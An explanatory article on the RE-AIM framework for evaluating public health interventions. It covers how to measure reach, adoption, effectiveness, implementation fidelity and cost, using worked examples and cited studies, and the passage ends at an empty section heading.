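# The RE-AIM framework for evaluating the population impact of interventions

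## Why RE-AIM was created and what it asks

RE-AIM is a public health framework for judging an intervention's effect on a whole population, whether the intervention is a counselling programme, a reminder letter, a new clinic routine or a law on food labels. The letters stand for the five things an evaluator measures: reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance. Glasgow, Vogt and Boles proposed it in *Evaluating the public health impact of health promotion interventions* (1999) for health promotion, the part of public health that tries to help people stop smoking, eat better or move more. Clinics, community programmes and companies have since used it, and Holtrop, Estabrooks and colleagues report in *Understanding and applying the RE-AIM framework* (2021) that over 700 publications explicitly use it.

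An invented example shows why anyone would want five measures. A town has 1,000 smokers, and its health department can pay for one of two programmes. Programme A is a course of weekly group sessions. Fifty smokers enrol and 30% of them quit, which makes 15 people. Programme B is a short talk with a nurse and a follow-up call. Six hundred smokers enrol and 5% of them quit, which makes 30. (Assume that nobody in the town would have quit without help.)

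A researcher who tested both programmes on volunteers would find quit rates of 30% for A and 5% for B, and would recommend A. That is the right advice for a smoker who is willing to attend the sessions. But the health department wants fewer smokers in the town, and B produces twice as many quitters. If A could enrol 100 smokers instead of 50, the two would tie. A department that has only the trial results cannot make this comparison, because they don't include enrolment in the town.

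### Efficacy and effectiveness

Efficacy is the effect of an intervention under favourable, closely managed trial conditions. Effectiveness is its effect under ordinary conditions, including harms and differences between groups as well as the average benefit. According to Glasgow (2006), in *RE-AIMing Research for Application*, efficacy studies tend to recruit similar, motivated patients and give them a structured, intensive programme at one or a few sites, while effectiveness studies look for varied patients and clinics and allow a more flexible programme. Many studies have elements of both, and Glasgow treats the two types as ends of a continuum.

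Whether a programme works can depend on who delivers it. *Evaluating the impact of health promotion programs* (Glasgow, Klesges and colleagues, 2006) describes a hospital programme for smokers that was highly effective when a trained cessation counsellor delivered it, but not when respiratory therapists did.

Researchers still have a good reason to control study conditions tightly. A real effect is harder to detect, and harder to attribute to the programme, when patients vary widely and staff improvise. Tight control therefore improves internal validity, which is how far a study shows that the intervention caused the result. But it often reduces external validity, which is how far the result holds for other people, settings and times. For example, a trial that excludes patients with a second illness gets a cleaner comparison, but its sample is less like the patients a family doctor sees.

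Which kind of validity matters more depends on who is asking. In *Beginning With the Application in Mind*, Klesges, Estabrooks and colleagues (2005) observe that researchers mostly want to know whether an intervention beats a control group. A practitioner wants to know whether it will work in her clinic. A policymaker needs to know whether it will work across many populations and settings, and better than the alternatives.

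Researchers usually report a trial's result as an effect size, a standardised measure of the intervention's effect. A common version divides the difference between the intervention and control groups' average results by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread. If an exercise programme adds 20 minutes of walking a week, and people's weekly totals have a standard deviation of 100 minutes, the effect size is 0.2. The minutes cancel out, so an evaluator can compare that 0.2 with the effect size of a diet programme. But the calculation uses only the people in the study, so the result is the same whether 5% or 60% of those invited agreed to join.

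### The complaint behind the framework

Klesges and colleagues cite an estimate by McGinnis and Foege that tobacco, inactivity and poor diet accounted for a third of all deaths in the United States in 1990. Researchers had by then developed health promotion programmes against each of these that did well in trials, but there was little sign that ordinary clinics, schools and workplaces were using them.

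Glasgow, Vogt and Boles put part of the blame on evaluation. Studies reported effects in selected volunteers but gave much less information about the people they left out, which clinics or workplaces would take up a programme, or whether anything lasted after the researchers left. *RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework* (Glasgow, Harden and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier literature that emphasised efficacy and gave practitioners little information about the staff and conditions behind a result. The 1999 paper warns that failing to evaluate all five dimensions can waste resources, create breaks between stages of research, and limit improvements in public health.

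Counts supporting the complaint came a little later. Dzewaltowski, Glasgow and colleagues (2004), in *RE-AIM*, summarise their group's review of published studies on smoking, diet and physical activity in health care, workplaces, schools and communities. Of these studies, 76% reported how many individuals took part, but only 16% gave any information on how many settings agreed to run the programme, and only 2% on whether those settings resembled the ones that did not. The reviewers were promoting RE-AIM, so they had an interest in finding a gap, but it is fairly simple to check whether a paper contains a participation rate, and they note that another review in the field reached similar conclusions. When a study left out the figure for settings, readers could not tell whether few or many had taken part.

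Practice was lagging too. Dzewaltowski and colleagues cite a national study by McGlynn and colleagues in which American patients received about half of the care guidelines recommended, and education and counselling only about 10% of the time. It is hard to say how much of that shortfall comes from poor reporting, because clinics have other reasons not to offer counselling, such as lack of time and money. Dzewaltowski and colleagues concede that fuller reporting alone would probably not close the gap.

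### Impact as reach times efficacy

The first two letters of RE-AIM come from an older idea. In 1996 Abrams and colleagues had defined the impact of an intervention as a product:

impact = reach × efficacy

*Assessing the public health impact of health promotion initiatives*, a guide from Canada's National Collaborating Centre for Methods and Tools (NCCMT), describes reach in this formula as the percentage of the population that receives the intervention. The product is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 for programme A and 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.030 for programme B. Multiplying each product by 1,000 smokers gives the 15 and 30 quitters.

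If *n* people in a population of *N* take part and each gains *e* on average, the total gain is *n* × *e*. Dividing by *N* gives the average gain across the population, (*n*/*N*) × *e*, which is the participation rate multiplied by the average gain per participant. This assumes that people who don't take part gain nothing and that *e* is the average gain among those who do. If *e* is a quit rate, the product is a share of the population. Glasgow, Klesges and colleagues instead multiply the participation rate by an effect size, which lets them compare programmes with different goals. The result is an index for ranking programmes, not a head count.

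Taking *e* from an efficacy trial can overstate a programme's impact. The trial's volunteers were probably keen to quit, but many of the 600 smokers who join programme B will not be. Widening a programme's reach may well lower its average effect, and multiplying the wider reach by the trial's effect would not account for that drop.

The formula needs effectiveness, and the framework's wording gradually moved that way. In the 1999 paper the E stood for efficacy. Dzewaltowski and colleagues wrote "Efficacy/Effectiveness (depending on research goal)" in 2004, and Klesges and colleagues used nearly the same wording in 2005. Both of Glasgow's 2006 papers used "effectiveness", which has been the usual reading since. Some later work kept the older term. Dunton and colleagues spelled out the E as efficacy in the title of a 2014 study of school nutrition lessons, and *Pragmatic Applications of RE-AIM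 for Health Care Initiatives* (Glasgow and Estabrooks, 2018) allows either word, depending on the design of the study. The E has to cover both because a tightly controlled trial measures efficacy, while a study in ordinary clinics measures effectiveness. "Effectiveness" probably became the usual term because it suited the kind of study the developers were asking for. By 2006 Glasgow was urging family medicine to run trials in many ordinary practices, with varied patients and realistic alternatives as the comparison.

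Even with the right E, the product of reach and efficacy describes only people who are already being offered the programme. Suppose ten towns each have one clinic and 1,000 smokers. Programme A comes with a visiting counsellor and needs only a room, so all ten clinics accept it. Programme B takes up nurses' time, and only three clinics agree. A produces 150 quitters, or 15 per town, and B produces 90, or 30 per participating town. Glasgow expects the opposite pattern more often, with fewer practices adopting intensive group visits because of their cost and complexity, while many offices send out a simple mailing that does little for each patient. Either way, comparing the programmes' total impact requires adoption, which measures how many settings take each one up, as well as reach and efficacy within a single town.

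Implementation and maintenance cover what happens after a clinic agrees to run the programme. If nurses in the three clinics skip the follow-up calls, smokers there are not getting the programme that produced the 5% quit rate. If half the quitters are smoking again by the next year, or the clinics drop the programme when the grant runs out, the count of 90 describes only the time when it was taken. Glasgow, McKay and colleagues (2001), in *The RE-AIM framework for evaluating interventions*, applied the five dimensions to the management of chronic illness and concluded that planners should base funding decisions on several of them, not only on efficacy in randomised trials.

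### The five dimensions and their two levels

Some dimensions describe the people an intervention is meant to help, and others describe the organisations and staff that deliver it. In RE-AIM, a setting is any organisation or site that delivers the intervention, such as a clinic, school or workplace.

| Dimension | Question for the evaluator | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many of the intended people take part, what share is that, and how closely do they resemble the rest? | Individuals |
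| Effectiveness (originally efficacy) | What does the intervention change for them, for better and for worse, and does this differ between groups? | Individuals |
| Adoption | How many settings and staff agree to deliver it, what share is that, and how closely do they resemble the rest? | Settings and staff |
| Implementation | How fully and consistently do they deliver it, with what changes and at what cost? | Settings and staff |
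| Maintenance | Do the effects last, and do settings keep delivering the intervention? | Individuals and settings |

The framework's developers call the resemblance in the reach and adoption rows representativeness. The 1999 paper already stressed the representativeness of "both participants and settings". Implementation was originally narrower than the table shows. According to Holtrop and colleagues, it first meant fidelity, which is how closely delivery follows the intervention as designed, and the developers added costs and adaptations later.

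New users often confuse reach with adoption because both are participation rates, but the two count different people. A nurse who agrees to counsel smokers counts towards adoption, while a smoker who attends the counselling counts towards reach. Similarly, effectiveness concerns whether the smoker quits, and implementation concerns whether the nurse follows the protocol. Holtrop and colleagues add that the framework was never meant to be limited to two levels. For a national law on food labels, the adopters might be legislators and agencies.

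The letters in RE-AIM are arranged to spell a word rather than to follow the order of events. A clinic has to adopt a programme before its staff can deliver it, and patients have to take part before it can help them.

Glasgow reports on a trial that shows how to fill in the rows. It tested a short programme to help smokers quit at four clinics of Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, in the Portland area of Oregon. The researchers invited all four clinics, and all took part. They invited every current smoker among the low-income women who came for general care or contraception, whether or not she wanted to quit, and 76% joined. Fewer than a third of these women intended to quit within the next month. The programme consisted of a nine-minute video, advice from a clinician, brief counselling and follow-up calls. Staff delivered most of these parts to between 85%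 and 100% of participants, but the calls to only 43%. After six weeks, 11% of the women had quit, compared with 7% of a control group that received only advice to quit.

Because 76% of the smokers invited joined, a lead of four percentage points comes to about three extra quitters for every 100 invited, though it would look small in an efficacy trial. An intensive course that only 5% joined would need to beat its control group by about 60 points to do as well. At six months, however, the quit rates were 11.6% and 8.5%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The perfect adoption figure covers four clinics that the researchers had picked for their diverse patients and had involved in the planning, so it is weak evidence about how a typical clinic would respond.

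### A reporting standard before anything else

Glasgow, Harden and colleagues say that the main goal of RE-AIM from the beginning was better assessment and reporting on the five dimensions, not necessarily improvement on all five. In an early proposal, Dzewaltowski and colleagues wanted to add seven items on external validity to CONSORT, the checklist that medical researchers follow when they report randomised trials, which then had 23 items on internal validity. With these items, authors would state the population to which they meant their result to apply. They would also report how many eligible people and settings they had excluded, how many had taken part, and how representative those were.

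Users have since applied RE-AIM to planning programmes as well as evaluating them, but it has been slow to become known for planning. In *Characterizing evolving frameworks*, Glasgow, Estabrooks and Ory (2020) objected to a review that cited only the 1999 article and classed RE-AIM as purely an evaluation framework. They accepted part of the blame because their own guidance had not always been clear.

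NCCMT, summarising the version on the developers' website in 2010, calls RE-AIM a set of criteria and adds that nobody had tested it for validity or reliability. It did not begin as a theory of why programmes succeed, and Holtrop and colleagues acknowledge that the original paper contained no "determinants", meaning causes that would explain a good or bad result. They direct users who want determinants to PRISM, a later model that adds contextual causes to the RE-AIM outcomes. For example, an evaluator who learns that three clinics out of ten accepted programme B knows where most of the potential quitters were lost, but she has to ask the other seven clinics why they refused.

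## Reach and adoption: counting the people and the settings that take part

Evaluators measure reach by counting the people who take part in a programme, and adoption by counting the clinics, schools or workplaces that agree to deliver it and the staff inside them. For both, they report the number, its share of all those who could have taken part, and how closely those who took part resemble the rest. Glasgow and colleagues also include in both definitions the reasons people and organisations have for not taking part.

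The number of people or settings taking part is usually easy to get, because somebody keeps an enrolment list. The share is harder to calculate because it also requires a denominator, the total number of eligible people or settings. Researchers use such different groups as the denominator that readers often can't compare two published participation rates.

### From a target population to a participation rate

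Suppose a network of clinics starts a walking programme for patients with type 2 diabetes. Its records list 2,300 such patients, who make up the target population. Doctors exclude 300 for whom the walks would be unsafe, leaving 2,000 eligible patients and an exclusion rate of 300/2,300, or 13%.

The programme's only coordinator asks the nurses which patients are likely to be interested and tries to invite 250 of them. Fifty have moved or never answer the phone. Of the 200 who receive the invitation, 160 join and 40 refuse. She writes down why each person refused, and uses the clinic records to compare the 160 participants with the other eligible patients on age, sex, neighbourhood and blood sugar.

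Her participation rate depends on the group she divides by:

| Denominator | Patients | Rate with 160 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who received an invitation | 200 | 80% |
| Patients she tried to invite | 250 | 64% |
| All eligible patients | 2,000 | 8% |
| The whole target population | 2,300 | 7% |

Both 80% and 8% are correct. Of the patients who heard the offer, 80% accepted, but the nurses had picked people they thought would be keen, so the network shouldn't expect the same rate among the others. Only 8% of eligible patients joined the programme, mainly because one coordinator can make only so many calls, so the low figure is weak evidence that patients dislike walking.

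An estimate of population impact should use the 8% participation rate. If a quarter of the 160 participants reach their walking goal, that makes 40 people, or 0.08 × 0.25 of the 2,000. Using 0.80 instead of 0.08 would give 400 people, more than twice the number who joined.

Researchers who use RE-AIM have not settled on one denominator for reach. *Fidelity to and comparative results across behavioral interventions* (Harden, Gaglio and colleagues, 2015), a review of 82 interventions, divided the number of participants by the number of people in the target population who had encountered the recruitment effort, which gives 80% in the walking example. *Evaluating Active U* (2009), a study of an online exercise programme, divided the number of people who registered by the entire target population. *RE-AIM in Clinical, Community, and Corporate Settings* (Harden, Smith and colleagues, 2018) describes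 a trial of an online health questionnaire that reached 49% of all eligible patients, including those nobody had contacted. Excluding those patients would have produced a higher figure.

Published rates vary with the denominator, much as the invented ones do. *A systematic review of reach, adoption, implementation and maintenance of Internet-based interventions* (Nacke, Zeiler and colleagues, 2021) covers 54 studies of online programmes to prevent eating disorders in adults. Four of the studies reported the people who went through screening as a share of everyone approached, with a median of 8.1%. Nine reported those who agreed to take part as a share of those eligible, with a median of 41%. Four others reported those who filled in the first questionnaire as a share of people who were eligible or already had a place in the trial, with a median of 87.1%. Some of the spread may reflect real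 differences between the programmes, but rates will tend to be higher when the denominator includes only people who have already shown some commitment.

Estabrooks, Bolyard and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying recruitment strategies to improve the reach of evidence-based health promotion*, found the same problem in 98 studies of recruitment. They propose reporting five proportions of the population: those who encounter the recruitment effort, those who respond with interest, those who enrol, those who attend and those who complete the programme. Suppose 100 of the 160 walkers attend regularly and 80 finish. Then 10% of the 2,000 eligible patients received an invitation, 8% enrolled, 5% attended and 4% finished. Most of the loss happened before patients had heard of the programme, so a second coordinator would probably increase reach more than a better leaflet.

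### Exclusions and refusals

A programme can raise its participation rate by excluding people. If the network also ruled out 1,000 patients because they had no car, the same 160 participants would make up 16% of the eligible patients instead of 8%, though the programme would have helped no more people. Klesges and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the percentage of the target population that their entry criteria excluded, as well as the percentage that refused.

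Half of the eating-disorder studies gave enough data to calculate an exclusion rate. The rates ranged from 0% to 93%, with a median of 25%. A high rate is not always a fault, because some of these programmes were for people with early symptoms or known risk factors and had to screen out everyone else. The rule about cars, however, excludes people who need the programme. *Assessing the Internal and External Validity of Mobile Health Physical Activity Promotion* (2013), a review of exercise programmes delivered by phone, advises against entry criteria linked to income, such as being able to travel to the site, and criteria that exclude people with other illnesses.

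The denominator should include people who refused to take part. Harden and colleagues often found researchers using the wrong denominator, and they warn against classing people who declined or couldn't be contacted as ineligible. If the coordinator did this with her 40 refusals and 50 unanswered calls, she would have 160 participants out of 160 eligible patients, a participation rate of 100%. The unanswered calls are harder to classify than the refusals, since some of those patients may have moved away or died. She can report the rate both with the unanswered calls included (64%) and with them excluded (80%).

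Knowing why people decline to take part helps an organisation decide what to change. Harden and colleagues cite an obesity-prevention trial among hospital staff in which 56% of those who declined had no interest, 19% had no time, 2% mentioned their health or family obligations, and 22% gave no reason. Shorter sessions might attract some of the 19% but would do little for the 56%, who might respond to a different programme or to none. Only about one in six of the eating-disorder studies reported why people declined.

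### Why a rate needs representativeness

Glasgow and colleagues describe a workplace wellness programme in which researchers first ran a short health survey at every participating site, without telling employees that a programme might follow. The survey included people who later chose not to join, whom an enrolment form would have missed. When the programme opened, employees with higher household incomes, more education and a better understanding of health information were significantly more likely to join.

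A participation rate alone doesn't show which groups took part. If a company has 500 office staff and 500 warehouse workers, and 400 of the office staff and 100 of the warehouse workers join a wellness programme, the participation rate is 50%. A second company, with 100 office staff and 900 warehouse workers, might then budget for half its workforce. But if each group joins at the same rate as at the first company, only 80 office staff and 180 warehouse workers will take part, which is 26%. The average health benefit measured at the first company may not apply to the second either, because four-fifths of the participants were office staff. And if the warehouse workers were less healthy to begin with, the programme may have widened the health gap between the two groups, even though half the workforce joined.

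Participants are sometimes unrepresentative because they need the intervention more than non-participants do. Only one of the 54 eating-disorder studies described its non-participants. In that study, eligible people who did not register had fewer worries about weight and shape, and milder symptoms of bulimia, than those who did. The programme had attracted the people with more to gain. An evaluator therefore needs to know how participants differ from non-participants and whether the differences relate to their need for the programme.

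Participants can also come to differ from the target population at several points. Glasgow and colleagues describe a community programme for African American and Hispanic or Latina women in which the African American women more often failed to meet the entry criteria, while the Hispanic or Latina women more often dropped out. By the end, participants were better educated, wealthier and older than the women the programme was for. Comparing only the women who enrolled with those who declined would have missed both losses. Glasgow and colleagues note that researchers used to compare treatment and control groups, or those who stayed with those who left. Neither comparison includes the people who never joined.

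Even a proper comparison can fail to show that participants are unrepresentative. In the 2015 review by Harden and colleagues, 37 trials had checked representativeness, and 17 of them had found at least one statistically significant difference. Where income, education or race differed, participants were more often well paid, well educated or white. But the number of characteristics compared ranged from one to 13, and researchers who check only age may miss a difference in income. The size of a difference is more useful to readers than its statistical significance, which also depends on sample size. A large difference may not be significant in a small trial, and a trivial one may be significant in a very large trial.

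### Adoption by settings and by staff

To measure adoption, the evaluator follows the same steps for organisations as for patients. She lists every setting that could deliver the programme, removes those that don't qualify, and counts how many she approached and how many agreed. She then compares the settings that agreed with those that refused, on characteristics such as size, location and funding, and asks the latter for their reasons. She repeats these steps for staff, because nurses may not take part even if their clinic director has signed up.

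The Diabetes Health Connection, an American programme that combined interactive technology with health coaches, shows how much adoption rates can differ between clinics and their staff. Glasgow and Estabrooks report that 20% of the clinics approached agreed to deliver it, as did 79% of the staff in the clinics that joined. The staff rate alone would make the programme seem easy to place, while the clinic rate alone might lead a reader to blame reluctant staff.

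If all the clinics had been the same size, 0.20 × 0.79, or about 16%, of the staff across all the clinics approached would have agreed. The true share was probably higher, since the clinics that joined tended to be larger. They also tended to belong to health maintenance organisations, American insurers that provide care through their own networks of doctors. The 79% is therefore weak evidence of how staff at a small independent practice would respond. Patient participation was 38%. If that is the share of patients at the clinics that joined, and all the clinics were the same size, about 8% of patients across all the clinics approached took part.

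The researchers behind the online health questionnaire did better with clinics. They approached 30 that served low-income patients, and 18 took part. According to Harden and colleagues' 2018 article, this required letting each clinic decide how to recruit patients and where to fit the questionnaire into its working day.

Even a good adoption rate doesn't show whether the settings that took part are typical. Glasgow and colleagues cite a ten-week nutrition course for third graders, children of about eight, which 39% of all third-grade classrooms in one state's public schools took up. This is a demanding measure of adoption because the denominator includes every third-grade public classroom in the state, not only those whose teachers had shown interest. But the evaluators had no information on how the participating schools differed from the rest.

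Suppose the state had 1,000 such classrooms, half of them in poor districts. An adoption rate of 39% could mean 195 classrooms in each half, or 340 in the richer districts and 50 in the poor ones. A state official who wanted to improve the diets of poor children would call the first result a success and the second a failure.

A rate for classrooms also combines two layers of adoption, schools and teachers. The 390 classrooms might be every third-grade class in 130 schools, or one class in each of 390 schools. In the first case, the head teachers had probably made the decision. In the second, the programme depended on one enthusiastic teacher in each school, and a school could lose it when that teacher moved. Separate rates for schools and teachers would distinguish these cases. Holtrop and colleagues mention staff under a supervisor, in a school, within a larger system, and a separate rate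 is useful for every layer at which somebody can refuse.

Few researchers collect this information. Of the 54 studies that Nacke and colleagues reviewed, 49 used a setting, most often a university, to recruit participants or deliver the programme. Nearly all named the type of setting, but only two gave an adoption rate. In one of these, 62% of the universities approached took part. It was also the only study to give a reason why a setting declined. None of the 49 described the settings that researchers had not approached.

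The lack of adoption data is partly excusable. Students could use most of these programmes from anywhere, so the university's role often ended with recruitment, and most of the studies were randomised trials testing whether the programme worked. But a university still has to allow the recruitment emails and posters, and somebody has to respond when a screening test finds a student who needs treatment. One research team thought the possible cost of that treatment might deter universities, but nobody can check this without figures from the universities that declined.

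### When nobody knows the denominator

A clinic network can count its patients, but a city that advertises a telephone quit line on the radio has no list of its smokers or record of who heard the advertisement.

Evaluators usually estimate the number of eligible people. If a city has 50,000 adults and a health survey finds that 14% of them smoke, there are about 7,000 smokers, and 350 callers make a reach of 5%. If the survey's margin of error puts the true figure between 12% and 16%, the city has between 6,000 and 8,000 smokers and the reach is between 4.4% and 5.8%, a range the evaluator can report in one more sentence.

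Surveys can also help researchers judge whether participants are representative. Researchers often cannot describe the people who declined, because those people never consented to share their data. Klesges and colleagues suggest comparing participants with similar people in the same area, using national health surveys, community surveys or the census. For settings, they suggest using online tools to estimate how many are eligible. A public register of schools or licensed clinics may work just as well.

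When an evaluator could only guess at the share of people who took part, she can report the number of participants and state that she doesn't know the share. Reviews may then exclude the study. Estabrooks and colleagues left out studies that had no denominator or participation rate, and their list of rejected studies, *Appendix D*, includes a paper on five years of a childhood weight programme. But dividing by whatever group is available, usually the people who came to an information session, produces a high rate that readers may mistake for reach.

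Participation rates are hard to compare when some denominators are estimated and others are exact. Estabrooks and colleagues found average participation rates of 43% in studies of children and 16% in studies of older adults, but they doubt that children are more willing to take part. They note that researchers recruit children through schools, where the pupils are already present and the register supplies the denominator. They make a similar point about workplaces.

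The absolute number of participants is a useful check on the participation rate. One community programme in their review, which organisers promoted through flyers, advertisements and local media, had a participation rate of 1% and 5,991 participants. Another study, which recruited patients by referral during their care, had a rate of 89.4% and 152 participants. Ranking by rate would put the second study far ahead, even though the community programme enrolled about 39 times as many people.

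### Counting organisations as reach

The most common mistake in applying RE-AIM is to confuse individuals with settings, typically by reporting the number of participating organisations as reach. Harden and colleagues checked how researchers had labelled their data, and every error they found was of this kind. Researchers had misreported the participation rate in one trial in ten.

Reach is easily confused with adoption because people naturally say that a programme "reached 45 companies". Suppose a manager invites 50 companies with 200 employees each to offer a stress-management course, and 45 agree. The adoption rate is 90%, but she reports it as the reach. If ten people at each of the 45 companies attend, there are 450 participants among 10,000 employees, and the reach is 4.5%. Multiplying the course's average benefit by 0.90 instead of 0.045 would overestimate its impact twentyfold.

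The mislabelled figure also points to the wrong remedy. If the manager thought reach was 90%, she would conclude that recruitment was nearly finished and might spend her budget on improving the course. The correct figures show that companies are willing but employees are not coming, so she would do better to ask employees why. The opposite error, reporting the number of participants as adoption, hides how many companies took part. Those 450 people could have come from 45 companies or from three, and a course that only three companies will host is unlikely to spread.

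Whether a person counts towards reach or adoption depends on whom the programme is meant to benefit, not on job title. If a hospital runs a back-pain programme for its own nurses, a nurse who attends counts towards reach, although she would count towards adoption if she delivered such a programme to patients.

A subtler version of the mistake is to count everyone an organisation serves. In their 2018 article, Harden and colleagues describe the American pharmacy chain Walgreens, which had 8,175 locations and 87 million holders of its rewards card. Its programme for tracking health habits had over one million users, which they call a vast reach. The number is large, but if all the users held the card, they made up a little over 1% of cardholders.

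## Effectiveness and implementation: what the intervention does and how well it is delivered

Walgreens could count a million users of its health-tracking programme without knowing whether any of them became healthier. It would need to measure effectiveness to find out, and it would need data on implementation to interpret the result. RE-AIM lists the two as distinct dimensions, but they are hard to separate in practice because a patient's result depends partly on how staff delivered the intervention.

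### Why one average is not enough

Clinical studies used to report mainly the average change in a physical measure, such as weight or blood sugar. Glasgow and colleagues want evaluators to also report quality of life, possible harms, economic results and differences between groups, since a programme can improve the average and still do badly on any of these.

In *Qualitative approaches to use of the RE-AIM framework*, Holtrop, Rabin and Glasgow give the example of a diabetes programme that lowers patients' haemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, by 0.8 percentage points on average and brings half of them below 8%. In their view, these figures only partly show whether the programme was effective. Patients and clinicians may care more about another outcome, or may think the change too small for the effort. If the diet made patients miserable, a quality-of-life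 questionnaire would probably detect it, but a blood test would not.

An average can also conceal harm. Glasgow and colleagues cite a children's weight programme whose evaluators asked the children how they felt about their bodies at the start and after six months. Of 34 overweight children, 16 became less dissatisfied and five became more dissatisfied, which leaves 13 with no change. The average alone would probably show an improvement, since about three times as many children felt better as felt worse. But about one child in seven felt worse, and with so few children the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 31%.

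Comparing the results with the baseline can't show that the programme caused either change, because some children's feelings would have shifted over six months anyway. The results still give staff a good reason to keep asking about body image and to decide in advance what they will do for a child who is getting worse. Glasgow and colleagues want evaluators to report more on such next steps.

Evaluators rarely find harms they haven't looked for. A programme that screens people for a chronic condition, for example, may stigmatise those it identifies. Glasgow and colleagues mention a diabetes programme in Thailand that improved patients' quality of life, but its evaluators did not measure unintended harms, so readers can't conclude that there were none.

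*Evaluation of a large healthy lifestyle program* evaluates HeLP-her Rural, an Australian obesity prevention programme that enrolled 649 women. After a year, the control group had gained 0.44 kg on average and the women in the programme had lost 0.48 kg, a difference of 0.92 kg (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.67 kg). The evaluators also reported that 76% of the women were still in the study, and that the programme worked equally well across groups defined by age, body mass index, income and education, although differences in effect between such groups are harder to detect than an average effect.

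The finding about groups is encouraging but weak. If the evaluators split the women into a richer and a poorer half, a rough calculation from the confidence interval suggests that the effects in the two halves would have to differ by about 1.5 kg for the difference to be statistically significant. That is more than the programme's average effect. The programme could therefore have worked twice as well for one half as for the other without producing a statistically significant difference.

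Economic results that follow from a programme's effects, such as lower medical bills, count towards effectiveness, while the money an organisation spends on running the programme counts towards implementation.

### Measuring fidelity

The three parts of implementation are fidelity, adaptation and cost. To measure fidelity, the evaluator lists the components in the protocol and checks how often staff delivered each one, for example from patient records, staff checklists or observed sessions. In 2006, Glasgow and colleagues proposed summarising the results as the median delivery rate across components.

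That median can hide a poorly delivered component. In the Planned Parenthood trial, the median across the programme's four components was at least 85%, but only 43% of the women got the follow-up calls. If the calls were what prevented relapse, the 43% would matter more than the other three figures together. It is safer to report the figure for every component.

Averages across staff can also hide differences in delivery. If one nurse delivers the whole programme and another delivers 40% of it, the clinic's average is 70%. Glasgow and colleagues therefore recommended comparing delivery between types of staff as well. A programme is more likely to work elsewhere if people with different training can all deliver it consistently.

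Evaluators also record how long delivery takes. In a study of 14 African American churches, researchers used either classroom or online training to prepare advisers to lead a cancer education programme. Every church completed its workshops, and most measures of delivery were similar for the two groups, but the churches with classroom-trained advisers took longer to finish. A busy congregation would want to know this before choosing a training method.

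Staff can deliver an intervention almost as planned while participants take in only part of it. Glasgow and Estabrooks describe the Children's Health and Activity Modification Program, a programme for children with obesity, in which staff delivered over 90% of the planned strategies. Parents, who were supposed to continue the work at home, correctly identified 66% of the content. The definition of implementation that Glasgow and colleagues used in 2019 covers both delivery by staff and participants' use of the intervention.

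### Why evaluators record adaptations

When implementation was defined only as fidelity to the protocol, evaluators had to count every departure from it as a shortfall. Yet staff nearly always change a programme when they start to use it. Glasgow and colleagues cite Mittman's proposal to document and assess these changes instead of ignoring or suppressing them.

The argument for doing so is that changes to a programme can either harm it or keep it working. Suppose a protocol for smokers requires a phone call in the first week after they quit. One clinic finds that its patients don't answer unknown numbers, so its nurses text them instead and respond to their replies. Another clinic is short of staff and drops the contact. Both clinics score zero on follow-up calls, but only the first supports its patients during the week when they most need help.

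*Use of implementation logic models in the Quadruple Aim QUERI*, about a group of projects in the American health system for veterans, offers a way to distinguish between the clinics. It measures fidelity by how consistently staff deliver the intervention's key functions. Changes to the form those functions take, made to suit local conditions or in response to new data, count as adaptations. In the example, the function is contact with the smoker in the first week, and a phone call is one form of it.

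This works only if someone knows what the key functions are. Researchers usually test a programme as a package, so they may have no evidence on whether the call helps because of its timing or because the smoker hears a human voice. A clinic could then relabel almost any omission as a change of form. Writing down the key functions before delivery starts makes this harder, though the list will still be partly guesswork.

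Holtrop and colleagues want evaluators to record what changed, who changed it, why, and what happened as a result. *Adaptation of a social risk screening and referral initiative*, also from the veterans' health system, used the RE-AIM dimensions to classify the reasons for changes. If a clinic switches to text messages to increase reach, an evaluator can check whether more patients took part and whether fewer quit. Without a record of the change and its date, the evaluator would see only that the results had shifted. The record also helps staff who use interim data to adjust a programme.

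### Cost, and a weight-loss programme in Colorado

Glasgow and Estabrooks ask evaluators to report at least the time and staff a programme requires, so that other organisations can judge whether they could run it. A fuller account separates start-up costs from ongoing costs, and staff costs from equipment costs. The Diabetes Health Connection cost $547 per participant, with an implementation rate of nearly 100%. The children's programme cost about $140,000 over two years, which is hard to use without knowing how many children took part.

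Besides the costs of delivery, an organisation pays to recruit patients and to persuade and train new clinics. *Comparing, Contrasting, and Integrating Dissemination and Implementation Outcomes* accordingly includes cost among its expanded indicators for RE-AIM. Patients may also pay for travel or lose wages, which a clinic's accounts would not include.

A programme can have a low cost per participant even if it doesn't work. Estabrooks and colleagues combined cost with results in a 2017 evaluation of Weigh and Win, a 12-month community weight-loss programme in Colorado. The study was a quasi-experiment, in which the researchers did not assign people to the programme at random. They used invoices sent to the programme's funder to calculate the cost per participant who lost at least 5% of their starting weight, a common threshold for a clinically meaningful loss.

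In *Cost effectiveness and return on investment*, Michaud, You and colleagues report that 33,656 overweight or obese adults enrolled over four years, at a cost of about $84 each, and that 19% lost at least 5% of their weight. Dividing $84 by 0.19 gives a cost of about $440 per participant who lost that much.

The success rate was 25% for African American participants, 20% for Hispanic participants and 19% for non-Hispanic White participants. Glasgow and colleagues report that the cost per participant hardly varied between groups. Dividing that cost by the success rates gives about $336, $420 and $442 per success. The programme cost least per success for African American participants because a larger share of them stayed and succeeded.

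These figures are approximate, and it is unclear which group the 19% refers to. Michaud and colleagues describe it as a share of those who lost any weight, who made up 40% of enrollees. If so, only about 8% of enrollees succeeded, and each success cost about $1,100. But in the inputs to their economic model, 15% to 20% of participants in each sex and weight category lost at least 5% of their weight, which fits a share of all enrollees much better. The same inputs are hard to reconcile with the comparison between groups, because the success rate in them is 13% for Black women with obesity and 20% for all women with obesity. The lower cost for African American participants is therefore less certain than the overall figure.

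There was also no randomised control group, and some people who join a weight-loss programme would have lost weight without it. If 5% of enrollees would have reached the threshold anyway, the programme produced only 14 successes per 100 enrollees, at $600 each.

Michaud and colleagues also projected that the programme would save $1,403 in medical costs over each participant's lifetime, or almost $17 for every dollar spent. The $84 is an implementation cost, while the projected savings are an economic outcome and so belong under effectiveness. The invoices are much firmer evidence than the savings, which come from a model of diseases that participants might avoid over several decades. One of the paper's authors also worked for incentaHEALTH, the company that ran the programme.

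### Counsellors and respiratory therapists

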